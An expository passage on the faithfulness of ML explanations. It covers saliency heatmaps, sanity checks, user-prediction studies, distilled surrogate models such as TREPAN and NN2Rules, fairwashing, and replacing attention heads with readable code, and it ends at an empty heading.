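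Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that SHAP's failures are not limited to awkward worst-case models that training might rarely produce. First, they analysed a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. They showed that for suitable baselines the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Second, they ran experiments on eight standard datasets, of which five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images.

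For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They measured how a network behaved near an example by changing one feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the outputs. They then checked whether they could use the attributions to predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The image result may slightly understate how useful the methods are, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read heatmaps by region.

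Their remedy is to skip the attributions and query the model many times near the input. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries find such an effect more than 90% of the time. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The loan applicant needs only one query, made by submitting the same application with a low income. This method is reliable, but the prediction comes from running the target model, which a customer who has only the heatmap can't do.

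*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If high income and low debt nearly always go together, retraining the bank's network could shift its reliance from one to the other with no loss of accuracy. The ranking must then either change after retraining or be wrong about one version of the network. Declaring a tie avoids this, but the ranking is then incomplete because it doesn't order every pair of features.

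### The part of a gradient that runs

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to plain gradients, because gradients do not use a distant baseline. The same paper proves that, for small enough changes, a gradient can perfectly separate features that the output is sensitive to from features that barely affect it.

Gradients also differ between the two banks' models. For the loan model's smooth formula, they are 1, 1 and 0. A formula built the same way for the second model has a gradient of zero for all three features, because changing any one of them leaves this applicant's score at 1.

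The gradient works here because it is part of something that runs. Simonyan and colleagues derived their heatmap from a linear approximation of the score near the input:

score ≈ w·x + b

The weights w are the gradient, and the constant b makes the approximation agree with the model's actual output at the input. For the loan applicant, this gives I + L − 1. Anyone can apply it to another application and compare the result with 0.5. It is right for this applicant and for all three applicants who differ in one answer. It is wrong on three of the eight rows, all of them applicants who have a guarantor but lack either a high income or low debt. (How far such local explanations hold in general is a question with its own theory.)

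The picture omits b and the signs of the weights, so the viewer can't distinguish I + L − 1 from 3 − I − L. Both equal 1 for this applicant and produce the same shading, but if income falls, the first drops to 0 and the second rises to 2. The bank could fix this by printing the signed weights and b beside the picture. The approximation would still be reliable only very close to the input, which for a photograph may mean only for changes too small to see.

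### Deletion tests

A heatmap can also support a prediction that hiding one region of an image will lower the model's score more than hiding another. Anyone who can query the model can check this with a deletion test, in which a program removes pixels in order of importance, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records how quickly the score falls. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall steeply. Like the earlier statement about higher income, this prediction can be tested even though it isn't runnable.

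In the loan example, deleting a feature could mean setting it to 0. When the tester deletes income, the loan model's output drops from 1 to 0, but the second model's output stays at 1 until low debt is also deleted. The same heatmap therefore does well on the deletion test for the loan model and badly for the second. The test detects this difference because it runs both models.

It is hard to choose what to replace the deleted pixels with. If a program paints them black, the network receives an image unlike any it was trained on, and the score might fall for that reason alone. One response is the remove-and-retrain test, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used to check its own heatmaps. It removes the most highly ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures how much accuracy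 falls. But the result depends on the information in those pixels rather than on how the original model used them. If income and debt were strongly correlated, a new loan model trained without income could rely on debt instead, even if the original model had depended on income.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review these tests in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and note that the scores depend on how the tester alters the features, and that different versions of the test can disagree. A deletion score therefore reflects both the heatmap and the method of deletion.

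### Does the picture depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) looks for a more basic failure, in which the heatmap has little to do with the model. A crude method for loans could shade every feature to which the applicant answered "yes". For the applicant with I=1, L=1, G=0, it would shade income and debt, which looks right, but it would do so whatever model the bank used. Similarly, an edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some heatmaps.

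"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network to memorise the wrong labels. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

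Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced the same pictures however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the heatmap's values were now unrelated to the original signs.

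These results were influential (the worry about random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stems partly from them), but later researchers disputed what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their correct heatmaps would then look alike. They designed tasks where the two should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso alone for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so the method passed.

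Another replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified produces a different heatmap when the model's weights are randomized. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that heatmaps of pure random noise get excellent scores on such tests, because two noise patterns hardly resemble each other. Plain gradients are quite noisy, which helps them pass, so the 2021 result may be less impressive than it sounds.

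Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only some of a network's layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so it should be pale in the heatmap both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In their deletion tests, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

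A heatmap that stays the same when the model's behaviour changes can't help anyone predict that behaviour. But a change in the heatmap shows only that the model's weights affect it somehow, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank heatmap methods.

### Can people predict the model better?

The most direct test is to show people heatmaps and ask them to predict what the model will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Alongside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers, and half the participants also saw heatmaps for those examples. People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The benefit is small and only just statistically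 significant.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study with 1,150 people and three tasks. Participants studied the network's answers on a few photographs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers on new photographs without heatmaps, so the colours could not give away the output. Another group trained with pictures that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph but had no connection to the network.

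The results depended heavily on the task. One network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, people without heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its answers and people with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. On leaves from two plant families, the figures were 78.6% without heatmaps and 86.3% with SmoothGrad. The third task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, and none of the six heatmap methods helped significantly.

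Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the network uses but not which features it responds to there. A viewer can easily name highlighted snow, but if a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, their size or something else. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

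Baer and colleagues tested something close to this under much tighter control. They drew 200-point curves and hid either a peak or a valley in each one, among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI called the curve class A if it contained the peak and class B if it contained the valley. The heatmap marked where the hidden feature was, without indicating which kind it was. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the true location:

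| Overlap with true location | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with perfectly placed heatmaps (100% overlap), only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. At 70% overlap, predictions were close to chance. It is unclear from the study whether predictions were really worse at 85% overlap than at 100%. These conditions were favourable, since the AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake.

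Ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% of people agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. That makes it hard to learn much about prediction from studies like *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the model. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests an explanation based on bird parts, is more useful here because it also measures simulatability.

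### Either of two reasons

It is also hard to show how features combine in a single heatmap. An applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor has Shapley values of 2/24, 2/24 and 5/24. All three features are shaded, yet losing any one of them would not change the approval. The model approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both high income and low debt, but the shading doesn't show which features belong together.

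Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that gave the network at least 90% of its original confidence. Some images contained several quite different sets, each sufficient by itself. They drew a graph that starts from these sets and shows how confidence falls as patches are removed.

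They then showed 60 students pairs of partly hidden photographs and asked which photograph in each pair the network would be more confident about. Students with Grad-CAM got 5.3 out of ten questions right on average, students with another heatmap method got 5.4, and guessing would give 5. Students with the graph got 8.6, though they took longer.

The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because the graph shows the network's confidence for some combinations of patches and the questions were about other combinations. But the same information is why the graph helps. It is close to a logical formula of "and" and "or", together with a sample of the model's outputs, so a reader can work out an answer from it much as a clerk does from the loan rule.

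### Finding the snow

The best practical case for heatmaps is that they have exposed models that rely on the wrong things. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset. The husky and wolf task comes from the original LIME study, which used a classifier deliberately trained on wolves in snow and huskies without it. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants in that study trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations of its mistakes. The much better predictions in Colin and colleagues' version of the task suggest that people learned something true about the model and did not merely become suspicious of it.

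This success is compatible with the theorem about guessing. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or LIME, and the viewers had more information than the attributions alone, since they could see the photographs and recognise snow. They inferred a rule such as "snow means wolf" from the highlighted background, and that rule gives a prediction for any new photograph of either animal. The heatmap was evidence for the rule, which fits the view of Merry, Riddle and Warren that attributions are not explanations by themselves. With the foxes, people saw equally bright heatmaps but apparently found no rule in them.

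A rule inferred from a heatmap still needs checking, because the highlighted background might contain trees as well as snow. An engineer can test the rule by pasting snow behind a husky and running the classifier again.

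## How closely can a distilled model reproduce the original?

People who inferred "snow means wolf" from a heatmap had fitted a simple rule to a classifier by eye. A program can do this more systematically by sending the target model many inputs, recording the outputs, and fitting a readable model to them, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. A fitted model that covers every input is called a global surrogate, whereas local surrogates, such as those LIME produces, cover only inputs close to one case. The program then measures fidelity (agreement with the target model, whether or not that model is right) on inputs it did not use for fitting.

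### A tree grown from queries

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed set of examples, and few of these reach the lower branches, so the tests there are often poor. TREPAN avoids this problem by making up new inputs and asking the network to label them. It works as follows:

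1. The network labels all the training examples, and these labels replace the true ones. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. It gathers at least 1,000 examples for that leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, it generates inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the root. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data.
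4. It finds the single yes/no test that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result is an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Each branch of the test becomes a new leaf. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once further queries make it 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs arriving there.
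6. The whole process ends when no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

Suppose TREPAN explains the loan network using tests on one feature at a time, with all eight rows equally likely. It first tests for a guarantor. The network approves everyone who has one, so that leaf needs no further splits. The other leaf receives half of the applicants, and "reject" is right for three quarters of them, so its value in step 2 is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. TREPAN splits it on income (debt would work equally well), which doesn't improve fidelity, and then splits the high-income applicants on debt, which makes the tree exact. An m-of-n test, "2 of {high income, low debt}", could replace the last two tests.

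Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

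TREPAN's trees had about 9 to 12 tests on average. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests and was less accurate. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for readability and did not ask people to use the trees. On the promoters, TREPAN's tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network's predictions, so a surrogate's accuracy is not a reliable guide to its fidelity.

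### Seven rows out of eight

If TREPAN stops after its first test, the loan tree is the short rule "approve if there is a guarantor", which has a fidelity of 87.5%. The one row it gets wrong is the applicant whose approval we have been trying to explain. The rule implies that this person needs a guarantor to be approved, but the bank approved the loan because of their income and debt.

This failure is more concentrated than the average shows. The distilled model agrees with the original on 75% of applicants without a guarantor, but on none of those in this group whom the original approves.

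The average also depends on who applies. If one applicant in a hundred has this combination of answers, the rule's fidelity is 99%, compared with 40% at the bank where six in ten do. At that second bank, "approve everyone" would be a much better surrogate, agreeing with the model about 83% of the time if the other seven kinds of applicant are equally common. On the evenly weighted table, "approve everyone" scores 62.5% and ranks below the original rule, so the change in applicants alone reverses the ranking. It is therefore useful to compare any fidelity score with what a constant answer would achieve on the same applicants.

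Testing on held-out data may not reveal the problem. If one applicant in a hundred has the troublesome combination, a random sample of 100 applications has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the rule would then get a perfect score. A bank could reduce this risk by reporting fidelity separately for approvals and rejections, and for people with and without a guarantor, but it would first have to think of the right groups.

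### Soft trees and readable code

TREPAN's tests give a definite yes or no. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that return probabilities instead. Each test has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a constant b. It sends an image x to the right with probability

p = σ(x·w + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every possible answer. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so the tree can learn all its tests at once, in the same way as a neural network. To classify an image, it uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

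Frosst and Hinton trained one decision tree on the true labels of handwritten digits, and another on a blend of those labels and a neural network's predictions. The first tree was 94.45% accurate, the second 96.76% and the network 99.21%. They didn't report fidelity, the share of images on which the distilled tree and the network agree, but it can be bounded. The two disagree on at least 2.45% of the images (the difference between their accuracies) and at most 4.03% (the sum of their error rates), so fidelity is between 95.97% and 97.55%. On a harder task with capital letters, the distilled tree was 81.0% accurate and its teacher, a group of networks, was 95.9% accurate, so fidelity was at most 85.1%.

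The digit tree is eight tests deep, so explaining one answer means looking at the filter for every test on the path. Some filters are easy to read, such as one that separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where strokes would close a 3 into an 8. But each filter is a picture of weights over pixels, so even though the tree can be run, its reader faces some of the same difficulties as the reader of a heatmap. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree works in a completely different way from the network. They intended it as a replacement, much as Rudin recommends for courts and banks, and in that role it doesn't need to be faithful to the network.

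At Google, Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, started from a model that was already fairly simple. Its score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

score = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function came from a large collection of decision trees, so its graph was jagged and had no short description. The researchers replaced each one with a curve made of a few straight segments. Their algorithm picks about 100 candidate positions for the joints and adds them one at a time, choosing the best each time. It then tries moving each joint until the fit stops improving.

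The result is a few lines of source code. In a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the curve for age passes through 3.13 at age 18, 0.59 at 21 and −0.72 at 46. A reviewer can see that the score drops steeply between 18 and 21, and can edit the numbers if a court objects to them. The same format reproduces all eight rows of the loan model, with two points for a guarantor, one each for high income and low debt, and approval for anyone with at least two points.

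With five segments per curve, the code did about as well as the original model on three of four datasets. On the fourth, from the Chrome Web Store, the ranking score fell from 0.460 to 0.454. Two features with erratic curves caused about half of the drop. Ravina and colleagues argue that such failures are informative, because behaviour that a few segments can't capture is hard to interpret. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust the original model, but an explanation that smooths out erratic behaviour still misdescribes the model.

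The close match also depends heavily on the choice of teacher. On a web-search dataset, the code scored 0.441 and its teacher 0.442, while a model that could combine features freely scored 0.485. Most of the gap between the code and the strongest model therefore arose before distillation.

### Exact rules from the weights

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers, the earliest from 1988, and describes the field's usual division of methods into three types. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, only query the network. Decompositional methods read its weights, extract rules for each unit, and combine them into rules that relate inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods also examine the units, but extract the input-output rules directly.

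For the loan network, a pedagogical method could submit all eight applications and fit a rule to the outputs. A decompositional method would use the weights to work out when each unit switches on, and derive "(I and L) or G" without submitting any applications.

Access to the weights can also save computation. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils certain networks into decision trees in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The fastest known algorithms for learning trees from data or queries are slower. The guarantee covers only networks whose internal structure contains information about the tree's intermediate steps.

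*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) used the network's weights to get perfect fidelity. The method handles networks built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where the same units are switched on, such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. NN2Rules works forward from the first layer and records, for each unit, which combinations of feature values switch it on and what it then computes. At the output, these records become a list of rules.

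Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides if a tomato is ripe. The weights of its two internal units look uninformative, but both units output 1 for red tomatoes of medium or large size and 0 for all others. The network classifies a tomato as ripe if these outputs add up to at least 1, so its exact rule is "ripe if red and not small".

Real data produced much longer lists. Although the networks had only nine internal units and the researchers had sorted every numerical feature into three bins, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year took 12,802 rules for the positive answers alone. The training data contained only 1,793 distinct positive cases, so a list with one rule for each would have been shorter, though it would not have matched the network on other inputs. The smallest list, for deciding whether a car is acceptable, had 182 rules. Part of the length comes from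 the algorithm, which processes features in a fixed order and so splits some broad rules into many narrow ones.

Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example cut the income list to 553, with 99.2% fidelity. Whether anyone could read 553 rules is another matter. (The cost of listing exceptions has a theory of its own.)

Lal and Mithal also tested a simplified TREPAN, which used only the training data and made no extra queries, and it showed a realistic version of the 87.5% problem. On the car data, it agreed with the network on 95.1% of test cases, but on only 38.5% of the cases that the network got wrong. The tree didn't reproduce most of the network's errors, so an engineer couldn't use it to find out why the network made them. The network was wrong on fewer than 4% of the cars, so the 38.5% figure is based on few cases. The shortened NN2Rules list had the same weakness,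 with 94.5% fidelity overall and 53.8% on the network's errors.

### Evolving short rules for clinical data

The most recent method here avoids long lists and doesn't need access to the weights. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for rules that imitate a network. It begins with 100 candidate rule sets. Each rule combines conditions such as "age is above 50" and votes for a class, and a default answer covers inputs that no rule matches. In each of 200 generations, the algorithm scores the rule sets by how often they agree with the network, combines parts of good ones, and makes random changes.

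A second version also rewards rule sets for having fewer conditions. It scores the two goals separately and keeps a range of candidates, from short and rough to long and exact, none of which beats another on both goals. The researchers then report the most accurate one.

They tested NeuroRule on small networks for three medical tasks, which were diagnosing breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. To see how the models cope with unusual patients, they trained on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range and held back the extremes. With the 90% split, the averages over ten runs for ordinary patients were:

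| Task | Network accuracy | Rules rewarded for agreement only | Rules also rewarded for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 93.8%, with 73 conditions | 96.1%, with 1.9 conditions |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 87.6%, with 75 conditions | 86.8%, with 6.5 conditions |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.2%, with 101 conditions | 71.6%, with 13.9 conditions |

Shorter rule sets did almost as well as longer ones, and sometimes better. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that long rule sets fit noise and that limiting their length prevents this.

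These figures measure accuracy against the true diagnoses. Agreement with the network guided the search, but the paper doesn't report it for held-out patients. With the 80% split, however, the breast cancer network was right about every ordinary test patient, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy is also their rate of agreement with the network. The rules used 1.5 conditions on average, which suggests that the network's behaviour on typical patients was not very complicated.

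For the extreme patients in the same experiment, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9%, while the short rules reached 92.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as a strength because the rules seem to have captured general principles. The rules are clearly better as a replacement for the network, but they must disagree with it on at least 16.6% of these patients, so a doctor who used them to learn how the network treats unusual cases would be misled.

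The researchers also tried the method without the original patient data, using random inputs labelled by the network. Accuracy usually fell, for example from 93.8% to 88.3% for breast cancer with the 90% split. They attribute the drop to the network's poor predictions in regions where it had little training data, which the rules then reproduced. If so, the rules were less accurate partly because they imitated the network more closely.

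The limits they mention include noisy or heavily skewed data, which may give the search a poor signal, and the randomness of the search. They have not yet tested how much the results depend on the network's design, and leave images and text to future work.

### Surrogates that hide what the model uses

Rudin's objection that a surrogate can use different features from the target applies even when fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0. A surrogate that outputs "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0 has 100% fidelity, even if the law forbids the model to use x₂.

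They then tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, which law students considered relevant. They fitted three sets of rules to the model, all with similar fidelity. They showed each of 41 law students either the model or one of the rule sets, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

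| What students saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. They also arose despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

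A company could exploit this deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for rule lists that imitate an unfair model but look fairer. It minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and a higher β puts more weight on appearing fair. For a model that predicts high incomes, the difference between men and women was 13 percentage points. The program found a rule list with a difference of 5.8 points and 90.8% fidelity. For a model that predicts reoffending, it cut the difference between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

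A surrogate can hide a lot of unfairness while rarely disagreeing with the model. Suppose men and women each make up half of the applicants, and the model's approval rate is 13 percentage points higher for men. A surrogate can close the gap by approving an extra 13% of the women. This changes only 6.5% of all decisions, so its fidelity would be 93.5%.

The program can also produce an excuse for a decision about a single person. For every woman the income model rejected while treating similar people unequally, the program found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among those people.

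Misleading surrogates can also arise by accident. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the "Rashomon effect", in which many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features. Fitting a surrogate only to the target's outputs does little to favor a model that relies on the same features as the target.

This criticism has good replies, but they all require access to more than the surrogate. An auditor who can query the original model can measure its approval rates for men and women directly, without relying on the fairwashed rules. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore their model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one of the six trusted it.

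Another remedy, as in Rudin's example about race, is to test made-up inputs that break the correlation. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which produces many unrealistic inputs but helps here because it breaks the correlation. In the two-feature example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetric around zero, the misleading surrogate agrees with the model only half of the time. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for fidelity on real data, but much less of one for fidelity on inputs chosen to separate the features.

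### Agreeing on answers and on reasons

A surrogate's errors also spread when people use it to explain decisions. The guarantor rule is wrong on one loan application in eight. But there are twelve ways to change a single answer on an application (four for each feature), and the rule is wrong about the effect of three of them, or a quarter. All three involve the applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor. According to the rule, gaining a guarantor would change this applicant's result, but losing the high income or the low debt would not. The reverse is true in each case.

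*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, Meta, June 2026) measured this kind of gap in language models. Researchers often study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the findings apply to closed ones. Unlike the surrogates above, these open models were not trained to imitate the target. The study compared eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their interfaces don't provide the probabilities that the method needs.

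For a yes/no question about a passage, the researchers recorded how strongly each model M favoured "yes":

ℓ_M = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, Δℓ_M, which is that sentence's attribution. For a surrogate S and a target T, this gives two scores:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

Here r² is the share of the variation in one list of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other list accounts for. On 3,270 questions from the BoolQ benchmark, the median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for prediction and 0.451 for attribution. Attribution fidelity dropped to 0.168 when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of the 385 comparisons across all tests.

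Models with similar internals could still have different reasons for their answers. Open models attended to nearly the same parts of the text (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Removing a sentence also changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but how far the change pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less similar across models (0.201).

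The headline gap between prediction and attribution is less impressive than it looks, as the study's own breakdown by correct answer makes clear:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

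Two competent models both score high on true statements and low on false ones, which produces a strong correlation even if they agree on little else. Within one kind of question, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons mostly disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. The gap therefore doesn't show that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Attribution fidelity is still low, though, and repeated measurements suggested that noise alone would not push it below 0.913.

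The average again combines very different results. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for guessing. On the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve its accuracy.

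All of this concerns questions with a fixed set of answers. Also, removing a sentence can leave a text unlike anything the models normally read. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it will be used to support. This is straightforward for a distilled rule if the original model is available. A tester can change one input feature at a time for both the rule and the model, and count how often their decisions change together.

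## Can parts of a language model be replaced with readable code?

A distilled rule imitates the outputs of a whole model, so it can reproduce the model's decisions without resembling anything inside it. To find out what one part of a model does, researchers can replace that part with readable code and run the rest as before. Attention heads in a language model are good candidates because many of them follow fairly simple patterns.

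### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each one. Most current language models are transformers, which update these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small conventional neural network, processes each token separately.

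A head computes a query and a key for every token, and a token attends most to the tokens whose keys match its query. For a text of n tokens, the result is an n × n grid called the attention pattern:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Row i shows how token i divides its attention. In models that write from left to right, such as GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The head then takes some information from each token, called its value, and sums these values, weighted by A. The pattern therefore determines which tokens the information comes from, but not its content.

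### A program for every head

Hayes and colleagues wrote programs for all 1,664 heads of four fairly small models: BERT (144 heads), GPT-2 (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3B (672). They treated each head as follows:

1. They ran the model on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and recorded the head's attention patterns.
2. They picked out the strongest 2.5% of the weights, listed them as pairs of tokens, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
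3. They scored the function, showed Claude the sentences on which it did best and worst, and asked for one revision.
4. They kept whichever version scored higher on new sentences.

This took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150. The score is Intersection-over-Union (IoU), which compares the real pattern A with the program's pattern Â:

IoU = Σᵢⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

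Every row of both patterns adds up to 1, so their IoU equals (1 − m)/(1 + m), where m is the share of attention that the program puts on the wrong tokens. For example, suppose a token gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the previous one, and the program gives all of it to the first token. Then m is 0.3 and the IoU for that row is 0.7/1.3, or 54%.

After writing the programs, Hayes and colleagues tried every program in a model's library on every head and picked the best one for each head. These programs had an average IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. A score of 69% means the program misplaces about 18% of the attention, and 79% means about 12%. BERT's heads were harder to imitate, possibly because its tokens can attend in both directions. The paper's appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), so these figures are best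 taken as approximate.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and all but one of TinyLlama's 704, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. So Claude was not very good at describing a head's behaviour. Much of the success came from choosing among hundreds of programs by scoring them automatically, which is possible only because the programs run.

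The frequent swaps suggest that many of the programs are generic, though a program's origin doesn't make it less accurate. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a large share of the heads. Hayes and colleagues warn that this category may hide important differences, since two heads can both attend to the first token most of the time and behave quite differently on the remaining tokens. An average over all tokens gives those exceptions little weight.

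### Replacement as a causal test

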